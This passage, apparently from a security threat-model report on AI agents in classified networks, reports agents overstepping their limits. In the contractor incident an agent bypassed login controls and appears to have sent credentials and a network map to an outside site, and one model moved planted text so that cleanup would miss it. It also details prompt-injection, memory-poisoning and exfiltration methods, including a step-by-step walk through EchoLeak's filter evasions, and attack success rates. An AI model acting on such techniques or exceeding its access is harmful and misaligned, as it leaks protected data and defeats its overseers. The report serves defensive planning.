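| Captured phones and disks | The previous owner, who may have expected the capture | Examiners copy everything, including file names, comments and hidden text that no person reads |
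| Open-source feeds | Anyone who can publish on the web | An automated transfer moves pages up from a less sensitive network |
| Partner submissions | An ally or contractor, anyone who has broken into their systems, and anyone they quote | Reports arrive under a trusted partner's name |
| Internal mail and shared files | Any account holder, and any other agent | The text is already inside |
| Tool output | Whoever controls the tool or the data it returns | The harness adds the result to the context |

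A planted instruction passes through the import controls at the boundary because it is ordinary prose in a valid file. Those controls were built for other dangers: a one-way link stops data from flowing back out, and a malware scanner looks for harmful code.

Classification labels show how much damage disclosure would do, not how far to trust the author. Files from a captured laptop may be marked Secret even though an adversary wrote them. The office therefore needs a second label that records where each text came from and stays with any passage copied into another report.

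A closed network deprives the attacker of feedback. Many of the strongest attacks work by trial and error, and a foreign intelligence service cannot easily see how an agent on a Secret network responds. It also does not know the agent's standing instructions or the names of its tools, which Dziemian and colleagues say a real attacker would have to discover separately.

But the attacker can practise elsewhere, because DISA expects an IL6 service to be a close copy of the commercial product, which anyone can rent. Even practice on a different model helps. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks, those that had beaten the most robust model worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. An open-source feed also makes repeated attempts easy, since the attacker can publish the same notice in hundreds of versions.

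### Instructions that outlast the task

An injection normally ends with the task, when the harness clears the context, but it can last longer if the agent has memory. If the planted sentence leads the agent to save a note such as "entries for this ship are duplicates", the harness will load that note into later tasks. By then the shipping notice is no longer in the context, and the instruction looks like something the agent learned from its own work. Security specialists call this memory poisoning.

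*Bad Memory* (2026) tested planted rules that told agents to reveal credentials, use tools without authorisation or favour a brand. In one case Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a planted rule in its behaviour file, refused to follow it and warned the user. But it left the rule for the user to delete, so the rule was still there in later sessions. Nobody watches the example agent as it works through its queue, so such a warning might go unread for weeks. In another case GPT-5.2 moved the planted text to a different file, where a clean-up of the original file would miss it.

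The agent's own output can act as memory too. If the office files summaries in the document store, a later search may return one that repeats the planted claim under the office's name. An analyst would reasonably trust that summary more than the foreign notice the claim came from.

The safest option is an agent without memory, and the example agent could summarise most reports without it. If the office keeps the memory, the harness should store the source and date with each note, delete old notes automatically and stop the agent from saving notes while outside text is in the context. If administrators find a hostile report, they can use the recorded sources to remove every note and summary that drew on it.

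### Measured success rates

#### Government tests and the public competition

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes early hijacking tests whose method is still useful. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, a public test framework that gives an agent an ordinary task in a simulated office, travel, chat or banking system and plants an attack in the data. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks against this model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking systems, so the attackers had not needed detailed knowledge of each one.

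Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five hostile goals, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Success rates differed widely between the goals, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files, and CAISI advises testers to report each goal separately.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a far larger public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted only if it caused the harmful action and kept it out of the agent's visible reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants hijacked every model at least once.

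Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios. The second figure is more informative about the threat from a foreign service, which needs to succeed only once. However, the participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models.

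#### Models from 2026

The newest models do much better on standard prompt injection tests. In Anthropic's July 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5, every attack on the browser agent failed across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

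Progress against hostile instructions is uneven. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across the models it tested, and more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the smaller GPT-5 Nano (8.4%). Failed attacks can also do damage, so an adversary who only wants to slow an office down may not need to hijack the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted most attacks, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when they were present.

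Near-zero results mostly come from attacks written in advance. Attackers who revise their text after each failure do much better, as two studies from autumn 2026 show. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) first tried fixed attacks on seven web agents and then allowed up to 64 attempts per task. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) used AI models as the attackers in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts in each. The table compares weaker and stronger attacks on the same model. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. The Opus 4.5 figures are Anthropic's own for coding agents, cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

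| Test | Model attacked | Success of the weaker attack | Success of the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% (best existing attack) | 81% (best new attack) |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% (1 attempt) | 63.0% (100 attempts) |
| *BrowseSafe++*, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% (fixed text) | 30.66% (up to 64 attempts) |
| *BrowseSafe++*, October 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.49% (fixed text) | 65.23% (up to 64 attempts) |
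| Kurakin and colleagues, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 0% (Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts) | 13% (Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts); 34% (full budget) |

The last row shows that a good test result can become outdated even when the defending model stays the same. Gemini 4 Argon blocked every attack by the weaker model, but the stronger attacker got through. An authorising official who relies on a test from the spring should therefore ask which attackers it used and whether better ones have appeared since.

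Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external filters, so they measured the model alone. They also chose harmless goals unrelated to the user's task, to test whether a model keeps to its instructions even when nothing looks dangerous. This test suits an enclave, where mail to another internal address also looks harmless.

Three models with published weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted the hostile instructions in only one scenario in 100. Some offices prefer such models because they can run and inspect them without a vendor. On these figures, those offices would have to rely almost entirely on controls outside the model.

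#### False answers succeed more often than forbidden actions

How often an attack succeeds also depends on what the attacker wants. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks that aimed only to change the agent's answer succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 40.57% of cases, compared with 7.90% for attacks that had to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found a similar difference when models wrote compliance documents from source files containing hostile text. With Sonnet 5, attempts to extract data succeeded 2% of the time, while attempts to falsify the document succeeded 45% of the time. The source files were synthetic and may be simpler than real ones.

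This is a problem for the example agent, whose main product is a summary. Developers have trained models to detect suspicious actions, and a harness can block a forbidden tool call. But the agent can make a false statement about a ship without a forbidden call, and the harness cannot detect that the statement is false. A threat model that covers only leaks and unauthorised mail would miss this easier attack.

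### Training, marking and filtering

Developers' main defence is to train the model on examples of the attack. According to SecurityBrief US, Google DeepMind used an automated attacker to generate realistic injections, then trained Gemini to ignore them and complete the user's original request. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (Google DeepMind, 2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date, but Gemini 2.5 Pro then had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in the Gray Swan competition. Later versions improved a great deal, and 2026 models from several developers resist attacks that used to work reliably. Training helps, but it works best against attacks that resemble those in the training data.

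Operators can also mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, a technique called spotlighting. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports tests in which this cut the attack success rate from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1, but made no difference on Kimi K2.5. Marking takes little effort and is reasonable to use, but reductions this small should not change an authorisation decision.

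A filter is a separate program or a second model that scans incoming text for signs of an injection, or scans the agent's proposed actions before they run. Filters stop copied and careless attacks, but attackers who can test their text against a filter keep rewording it until it passes, and AI models now do much of that rewording. Kurakin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and colleagues that defeated twelve published defences this way, raising attack success rates from nearly zero to over 90%.

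A commercial product also did better in testing than against a determined attacker. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of the automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 0.00% of the time over 72 scenarios, each run ten times. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs, without telling the model to do anything harmful.

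Intelligence reports are unusually hard to filter because they are full of genuine orders. An intercepted message from a commander to a unit looks much like a command to the agent. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the example agent's reports, staff would have 20 to check every day. An adversary could also get a true report held back by adding a suspicious sentence to it. Flagged reports therefore need to go to a person promptly.

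Even vendors with strong test results do not promise to solve prompt injection completely. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has said it may never be fully solved. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem you solve once and move on from.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

Another group of defences assumes that the model will sometimes follow planted text and limits what can happen when it does. The best known is CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, which divides the work between two models. One sees the user's request but no untrusted documents, and writes the plan as a short program. The other reads the documents and returns information from them but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks every tool call against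 fixed rules.

Suppose an analyst asks the example agent to summarise the day's reports on a port and mail the result to the port desk. The planning model writes the steps (search, summarise, send) and takes the recipient from the analyst's request. The reading model then opens the shipping notice with the planted sentence. It may obey the sentence, but it has no mail tool and cannot add a step or a recipient, so the worst it can do is return a bad summary.

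FIDES, a related design, attaches security labels to data and controls where labelled data may go. The approach is attractive for an enclave because it already works with labels, but the enclave would need separate labels for sensitivity and for trust in the source.

These designs reduce what the agent can do. Michael and Roesner report that systems that separate privileges this way are hard to keep flexible while a task is running, and that enforcement by fixed rules requires very precise policies. If an ordinary agent read in a report that a cargo had moved to a second port, it would search for that port next, but a fixed plan includes that search only if someone anticipated it. The office can add a follow-up search to the plan in advance or ask the analyst to approve a new plan. If the agent instead rewrites its own plan after reading the report, planted text can influence the plan again.

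The rules are also hard to write. A rule against mailing anything derived from an outside document would be safe, but it would block every summary the agent exists to send. A workable rule has to allow summaries to named recipients and prevent outside text from determining the recipient, the attachments or the search terms. The example agent repeats a few predictable tasks, so it would lose less from a fixed plan than a general assistant would.

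Offices should not assume that a vendor's agent works this way. None of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed fully combined low effort for users, formally defined policies and enforcement without AI, and none had enforcement software that had been proved correct. The five commercial agents they tried mostly relied on frequent approval requests or on an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect. People who see too many approval requests tend to grant more than they should. If the vendor does not supply a fixed-plan design, the office may have to build one into its own harness.

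A fixed plan does not prevent a false summary, because the model that reads the reports still has to interpret them. The office can limit the damage by having the harness link each statement to the report behind it, so that a duty officer can open the original before acting. It can also require a second, independent source for any claim that would change a decision. Someone has to read a sample of the originals to find reports that the agent has wrongly left out. Reading fifty a day would take under two hours at two minutes each.

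## How protected data leaves the enclave

The example agent moves protected text as part of its normal work, because every summary takes information from a Secret report and puts it in someone's inbox. Exfiltration is the same movement, but to a person or place not authorised to hold the data. A foreign service can cause it with planted text, or an agent can do it by mistake while trying to finish an ordinary task.

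### Three conditions for theft

An attacker can use planted text to steal data only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could send the data to the attacker. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

The example agent fully meets the first two conditions, because it can search the whole document store and it reads reports that outsiders wrote. It only partly meets the third, because its mail tool can reach only internal addresses and a foreign intelligence service has none. To receive the data, the service would need an accomplice on the network, a stolen account, or someone who later carries the message out.

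Removing any one condition stops the theft. The office cannot remove the second, since reading foreign text is the agent's purpose, but it can reduce the first by turning off the search tool for tasks that need only one report. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025, and writes that vendors usually fixed them by removing the third condition, the agent's means of sending data out.

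Filters may block attacks, but they do not remove any of the conditions that let protected data leave the enclave. Willison calls a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who published 20 versions of a malicious notice would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

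The team has to recheck the three conditions whenever it adds a tool, because a single tool can meet all of them. One GitHub connector could read public comments that anyone can write, open private projects, and propose code changes where outsiders could see them. The conditions can also be met across several tasks, if the agent acts on a poisoned memory note from an earlier task when it can search the document store.

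An accidental leak requires only access to protected data and a way to send it out of the enclave. A threat model that also requires planted content will miss these leaks.

### The ways out

| Way out | How the data leaves | On the example agent's network |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | The agent puts protected text in the address of a page, and the site's owner reads it in the server log | No outside sites, but internal servers keep the same logs |
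| Link or image in an answer | A click, or the automatic loading of an image, sends an address that contains the text | Possible between internal servers |
| Mail | The agent sends text to the wrong person | Any internal address, unless the harness limits recipients |
| Tool or model call to a vendor | The harness sends the context to servers that the vendor runs | None if the model and every tool run inside |
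| Logs and telemetry | Error reports and usage records contain copies of what the model read | Fault reports to the vendor |
| Code commit | The agent saves a password or a passage in code that more people can read | None unless the office adds a coding tool |
| Transfer between networks | Protected text travels inside a file that someone releases | Summaries sent to allies or to a less sensitive network |
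| Answer to a user | The reader lacks the clearance or the need-to-know | Any analyst with an account |

Web requests are hard to control because the address can carry data. If an agent asks for a page whose address ends in a source's name, the site's owner learns the name even if no such page exists. Lists of approved sites do not solve this. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that fetching a public page is normally acceptable unless the address contains confidential data, so always permitting the site is insecure and always blocking it is too restrictive.

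An attacker can also lead an agent with a browser to a site the attacker controls. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Google's coding tool Antigravity. PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that looked like an integration guide. Gemini then collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and a second agent sent them out by visiting a malicious site.

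Links can carry text that the reader cannot see. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and write what it found into a clickable link, using characters that do not show on screen. The data left when the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

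If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the customer may have no record of the leak. In the ShadowLeak attack of 2025, a crafted email contained instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to find sensitive mail in the user's inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the service itself, so it could be missing from the user's browser history and the employer's monitoring, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

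Tools inside the enclave can create a similar gap in monitoring. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary, where a compromised agent could use them to remove data, or a faulty tool could leak it, without anyone noticing. They recommend human approval for network egress, data loss controls tuned to how agents behave, and enclaves in which agents cannot write to the logs.

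An answer to the wrong user never crosses the edge of the network, but the data has still reached an unauthorised person.

### EchoLeak from mail to leak

EchoLeak is the best documented complete attack chain. Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' write-up. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and chats that the employee can open and adding the matches to its context. The attacker had no account in the organisation and could only send email to it.

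1. The attacker sends an employee a long email that repeats the same instructions under several headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. Each heading matches different questions, so Copilot is more likely to find the email.
2. The email addresses its instructions to the human recipient and never mentions AI. Microsoft's injection classifier does not flag it.
3. The employee later asks Copilot about one of those subjects. Copilot's search puts the email into the context next to internal material.
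4. The instructions ask for the most sensitive item in the context, added to the end of a web address that belongs to the attacker. Copilot writes the address into its answer.
5. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but the filter recognises only the usual way of writing one. The attacker's instructions use another valid notation.
6. The instructions ask for an image instead of a link. The employee's browser loads images automatically, so nobody has to click.
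7. The browser accepts images only from a list of approved sites. One of them, a Microsoft Teams service, fetches any address that it receives. It passes the request to the attacker's server with the secret inside.

The email also told its recipient never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image. The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including earlier conversation, retrieved files and mail.

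Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and investigators have not reported any criminals or spies using the flaw.

Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The new part was that the victim did not have to click anything. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, which overstates its novelty given the Copilot flaw of February 2024.

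EchoLeak got past four safeguards: the classifier, the link filter, the list of approved sites and the citation of sources. The researchers defeated them one at a time, improving the attack until it passed all four. An authorising official should therefore not multiply the failure rates of stacked defences unless testers have attacked the whole stack. Multiplying assumes that the defences fail independently, in which case four that each stop 90% of attacks would let through only one attempt in 10,000.

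The list of approved sites that Ravia published includes an address under ic.gov, the domain of the US intelligence community, among ordinary commercial ones. The commercial and classified versions of the product therefore probably share some settings. A reviewer should check whether each entry on the approved list in an enclave's copy will forward requests elsewhere.

### The Accenture contractor's agent

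On 29 October 2026 WIRED published a report by Vittoria Elliott about an AI agent on a Pentagon network. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the company involved disputes it. The details here come from Constantin's *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (2026) and from *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), an account of the WIRED report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Earlier in 2026, an Accenture contractor connected a Defense Department system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to WIRED's sources, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026). Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds controlled unclassified information (CUI) and runs on NIPRNet, a heavily secured network that connects to the internet.

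The contractor gave the agent their own login credentials so that it could write code and start cloud servers. The credentials provided administrative access and let the agent bypass the controls in the normal login process. The agent wrote code and saved it into the system under the contractor's name.

The agent needed internet access for its tasks. While online, it appears to have sent the login credentials, passwords and a map of the network to a third-party website. WIRED did not name the site, to avoid adding to the risk. NIST had flagged the site as high risk because of a flaw that could let attackers inject instructions into a coding agent and steal credentials.

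The agent ran for two months before anyone discovered it. The sources say that Accenture's staff did not at first treat the matter as serious or urgent, and that the company did not initially report it to the government. Contractors must report such incidents within 72 hours. One source called the incident "100 percent a national security threat".

Accenture told WIRED that the allegations were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who investigated. The Defense Department said it does not comment on the status of its networks. Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, which forbids bypassing security controls, such as authentication and monitoring, without authorisation. The Defense Department had already barred its staff from using Claude.

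No official body has publicly confirmed the incident. WIRED wrote only that the agent "appears" to have sent the data. One source said it was unclear what the website did with the data or whether it still has it. WIRED found no evidence that hackers had entered Secret or Top Secret systems.

If the account is accurate, the data leaked without an attacker. The agent had access through the contractor's login, and the data got out because the agent needed the internet. There was probably a second way out, because an agent on a personal Claude Code account sends its context to a model on the vendor's side. Whatever the agent read would have left NIPRNet as a normal part of its work.

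Threat models usually describe the agent that an office plans to run, but this agent belonged to an individual. The team should therefore add an unapproved agent to its list of actors for any network with an internet connection. Administrators can block the addresses of unapproved AI services and raise an alert when an account contacts a new destination. They can also require logins tied to a physical device, which a person cannot simply paste into a program.

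Contractors face the commercial pressure behind such cases whether or not the sources are right. The founder of Hunter Strategy, a Washington IT consultancy, told WIRED that contractors have to deliver faster and more cheaply but may lose work if they admit to an incident. WIRED counted more than $3.5 billion in US federal contracts held by Accenture, including nearly $605 million from the Defense Department.

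### How harmless items add up to a secret

The contractor's agent reportedly sent both passwords and a network map. These are much more dangerous together than separately, because the map can help an intruder find the machines that the passwords open. This is aggregation, the effect that Wallin warned about in declassified documents.

Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, told WIRED that the location of hazardous materials and the weak points of a storage site may each be unclassified, but a document that contains both could deserve classification. US rules allow officials to classify a compilation if it reveals a connection that its parts do not.

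Suppose the example agent reads in three separate reports that fuel deliveries to a port have doubled, that a ship's repairs finished early, and that the crew's leave ends on Thursday. An analyst would learn little from any one report, but a summary of all three would let them estimate when the ship will sail.

People have always been able to make such connections, but they read slowly and work in separate offices. The agent reads 2,000 reports a day, which form nearly two million possible pairs, more than any classification officer could review. It can also put a secret together without detecting that it has done so, because a summary organised by port will place the three facts side by side.

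A user can piece together protected information by asking repeated questions. Fifty answers may each be suitable for an analyst's clearance but together reveal something that no single answer does. Similar collections build up in the agent's memory and logs without anyone asking for them.

An office can list the combinations of subjects it already knows are sensitive, such as ship movements with crew rosters. The harness can then keep those subjects in separate stores and refuse to load both in one task, or send the resulting summary to a person for review. It can also limit how many documents a task may draw on. Nobody can list every dangerous combination in advance, so the threat model should record this as a residual risk even if all the labels are correct.

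### Information-flow control

#### No read up, no write down

Access checks determine who may open a document but do not control what happens to its contents afterwards. Information-flow control governs where the contents can go by attaching a label to the data and checking that label each time the data moves.

The best known rules come from a model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote at MITRE in the 1970s for US military computers. Suppose L(s) is the level at which a person or program is working and L(o) is the level of a document. The model has two main rules:

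- **No read up.** The program may read the document only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- **No write down.** The program may write to the document only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

Here "A ≥ B" means that A has at least as high a classification as B and includes access to every restricted programme in B. Under both rules, information can only stay at its level or move up.

The second rule exists because programs may contain hidden instructions. It seems strange when applied to people, since a cleared officer can read a Secret report and still write a public letter without disclosing secrets. But a program that can read Secret files and write public ones can copy Secret data into a public file without its user knowing. An agent that has read a planted instruction poses the same risk.

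The Bell-LaPadula rules have two drawbacks for agents. An agent that works at Secret must mark all its output Secret, even a summary of a public shipping notice. The rules also protect only secrecy, so they allow a public web page with a planted instruction to move up into a Secret network.

#### Labels that follow the data

Newer systems calculate a label for each piece of data as the agent works. In Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), each label has a secrecy part and a trust part. The secrecy part can be a list of permitted readers, and text that draws on two documents may go only to people on both lists. If either document is untrusted, so is the resulting text.

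An enclave would also keep the classification level. For a summary of two reports, the calculation would look like this:

| Item | Level | Permitted readers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A, from an analyst | Confidential | Port desk, duty office, fleet desk | Trusted |
| Report B, an intercepted letter | Secret | Duty office, fleet desk, liaison office | Untrusted |
| Summary of both | Secret | Duty office, fleet desk | Untrusted |

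The summary takes the higher level even if it seems to contain nothing from Report B. The model had both reports in its context when it chose each word, and nobody can reliably tell which report affected which sentence. Report B might have led the model to stress one detail of Report A or omit another. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the combined label of everything the model read. They mention more permissive methods that identify which inputs mattered and regenerate the answer from those alone.

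The harness checks the labels before each tool call. Under the secrecy rule, it sends a message only if every recipient is a permitted reader, so the port desk could not receive the summary above. The trust rule allows an action with consequences only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to take it. The secrecy rule does not stop a prompt injection, but it limits the damage, because a hijacked agent can still send data only to permitted readers.

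Some systems require only one of the two rules. In the evaluation of FLOWSH, which applies labels to an agent's command line, Kim and colleagues let confidential data go to any website if the agent had read only trusted material. This policy makes sense for an individual who may choose to share a file, but not for an enclave, where an analyst's request is not enough to release a Secret report. The policy could also have allowed a leak like the one in the Accenture account, if the contractor's agent had read only trusted files before it sent the passwords. An enclave should always enforce the secrecy rule and leave exceptions to its normal release process.

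#### Keeping labels from rising too far

With simple label tracking, once an agent has read one untrusted report, everything in its context counts as untrusted, and the trust rule blocks its next message. FIDES avoids this by splitting the work between two models, much as CaMeL does. It stores the report under a name that the main model can use without seeing the text, and a second, isolated model writes the summary.

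The main model sometimes needs information from the report. FIDES can limit the isolated model to a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no, and a policy may treat such a short answer as safe to act on. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but 27 of them are enough to pass on an eight-digit number. The harness should therefore limit the number of such answers in each task.

#### What the tests found

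With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI also used. With OpenAI's o1 model and the policies enforced, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent with label tracking. The models and attacks are now old, but the protection does not depend on the model detecting an attack.

The tests of FLOWSH used GPT-6.2 Sol, a current model, and made the harsher assumption that the attacker controlled everything the model produced once hostile text reached it. Without human approvals, none of 40 attacks on FLOWSH succeeded. All 51 attacks succeeded against an agent with no restrictions, and three of 39 succeeded against a standard sandbox.

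The protection greatly hindered the kind of work the example agent does. Kim and colleagues sorted their office tasks by the data each needed.

| Data the task needs | Completed without approvals | Completed with a person approving |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public or confidential | 18 of 18 runs | 18 of 18 runs |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 runs | 6 of 6 runs |
| Untrusted and confidential | 6 of 27 runs | 21 of 27 runs |

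The example agent nearly always works in the last row, since it reads foreign text and Secret reports together. With a person available, tasks in that row needed about 2.5 approvals for each completed run. At that rate, 2,000 tasks a day would require about 5,000 approvals. The example agent should need far fewer, because its tasks are predictable and its usual recipients are already permitted readers. But an office should measure the number in a trial before assuming that staff can cope.

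The tests also assumed that the approver never makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Label tracking helps mainly by reducing the number of requests. In 39 of 45 attack runs, FLOWSH's first request was for the attack itself, so the approver's attention had not been reduced by earlier, harmless requests.

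#### What labels miss

Label tracking covers direct copying of data but not everything an observer can infer. If the example agent searches a restricted store only when a report mentions submarines, someone who sees the search can infer that the report mentions them without reading it. Costa and colleagues also leave out clues such as timing and message size. Blocking all of these leaks would stop the agent from doing almost anything after it had read a secret.

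Labels do not solve the problem of aggregation, where combined information is more sensitive than any of its sources, because the label on the combined output is never higher than the highest label among those sources. A wrong label on a source document also carries through to every summary that draws on it.

Labels must also stay attached to data in storage. FLOWSH keeps them with each file, so the same restrictions apply in later sessions. The example agent's harness would have to do the same for memory notes, logs and filed summaries. Otherwise, an agent could remove a label just by saving a passage and reading it back.

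### Whether an air gap settles the matter

Most of these attacks end with a request to an outside server, and an air-gapped network has no route to one. EchoLeak would have failed there at the seventh step. The reported leak in the Accenture case could not have happened in the same way either, because the agent would have had no website to contact. An air gap is one of the strongest controls available because it works no matter what the model produces.

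However, many agents do not work behind one. GenAI.mil serves its users on NIPRNet, and so did the system in the Accenture account. The contractor's agent reportedly ran for two months, which also shows that administrators may not know about every connection their users make.

An air gap also doesn't prevent leaks inside the network. Thousands of people may have accounts on a Secret network, and few of them have a need to know the names in a particular file. A foreign intelligence service with one recruit among them could plant text that makes the AI agent send the names to a mailing list the recruit can read. The recruit wouldn't have to open the file, and the logs would show an ordinary message from the agent.

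Data also leaves isolated networks on purpose. Offices release summaries to allies, move files to less sensitive networks and return fault reports to vendors. A planted instruction could make the agent use invisible characters, like those in the Copilot flaw of 2024, to hide a name in a summary that seems suitable for release. A reviewer reading the summary on screen would not see the name. The release filter should therefore delete every character that does not display. Rebuilding the document from its visible text is safer than passing on the original file.

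Software can also bring a backdoor into the enclave. 凤凰网 reports that some tools and code are tested on NIPRNet before the department installs them on isolated networks. Someone with stolen credentials could add a backdoor during testing. Williams said that the government's automated code checks look for vulnerabilities and may not recognise a deliberate backdoor as one, and that AI produces code much faster than people can review it. Experts raised this as a possible risk, and WIRED did not report that it had happened. A backdoored tool on the isolated network could not contact its maker, but it could copy secrets into files that staff later release.

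The threat model should describe the air gap as a list of exceptions. For each route across it, including removable media, one-way links, release filters, software updates and fault reports, the team records what may cross, how often, and who approves it. The team can then test each route by placing a marked but harmless passage in the document store and checking whether it appears on the other side.

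## How a model or vendor learns from protected data

Covert learning is the retention of protected data in a model's weights, an agent's memory or a log without the data owner's knowledge or consent. It can happen even when the data stays inside an enclave. For example, a model trained on Secret reports may repeat parts of them months later to a user who had no access to the originals.

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Training sets them, and ordinary use doesn't change them. When the example agent reads a report, the model uses the text only while it is in the context. The text can change the weights only if someone collects it and runs a separate training process. The first thing to look for is therefore any place where software around the model keeps copies of the text that someone could train on later.

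### Six routes and who holds the result

| Route | Who holds the result | How long it lasts | Whether the data owner can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on government data | Whoever keeps the tuned weights: the office, a contractor or the vendor | Until someone deletes every copy, backup and later model built from it | Yes, if the owner supplied the data; otherwise only by testing the model |
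| Reinforcement from user feedback | Whoever runs the training, often the vendor | As long as the ratings file and the model trained on it | Rarely, because users see only a rating button |
| Agent memory and retrieval indexes | The office, if both run inside the enclave | Until someone deletes the notes and rebuilds the index | Yes, by inspecting the storage |
| Cached prompts | Whoever runs the model | Usually minutes or hours | Rarely; the main outward sign is a faster reply |
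| Safety-monitoring logs | The vendor, or the office if monitoring runs inside | As long as the contract allows, and often longer for flagged text | Only from the contract and the vendor's own records |
| Outputs used to train another model | Whoever trains the second model | As long as that model and its successors | Hardly ever, once the outputs have left the office |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers often freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a large grid of weights W with W + (a/r)BA, where B and A are two thin grids, r is the width they share (the rank) and a is a fixed scaling constant. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, full training would adjust 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter adjusts 65,536. The adapter is a small file that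 works with any copy of the same base model, so one person could carry away everything the tuning added.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well. When users supply the scores through a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the rating is usually sent along with the rated conversation. If an analyst marks down a summary and explains which source it missed, that explanation adds new protected text to a training file.

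A retrieval index helps the search service find passages by meaning. It stores each passage as a list of numbers. Researchers have reconstructed text from such lists, so the index needs the same protection as the documents. If an administrator deletes a report from the document store, its entries can remain in the index unless the software removes them too.

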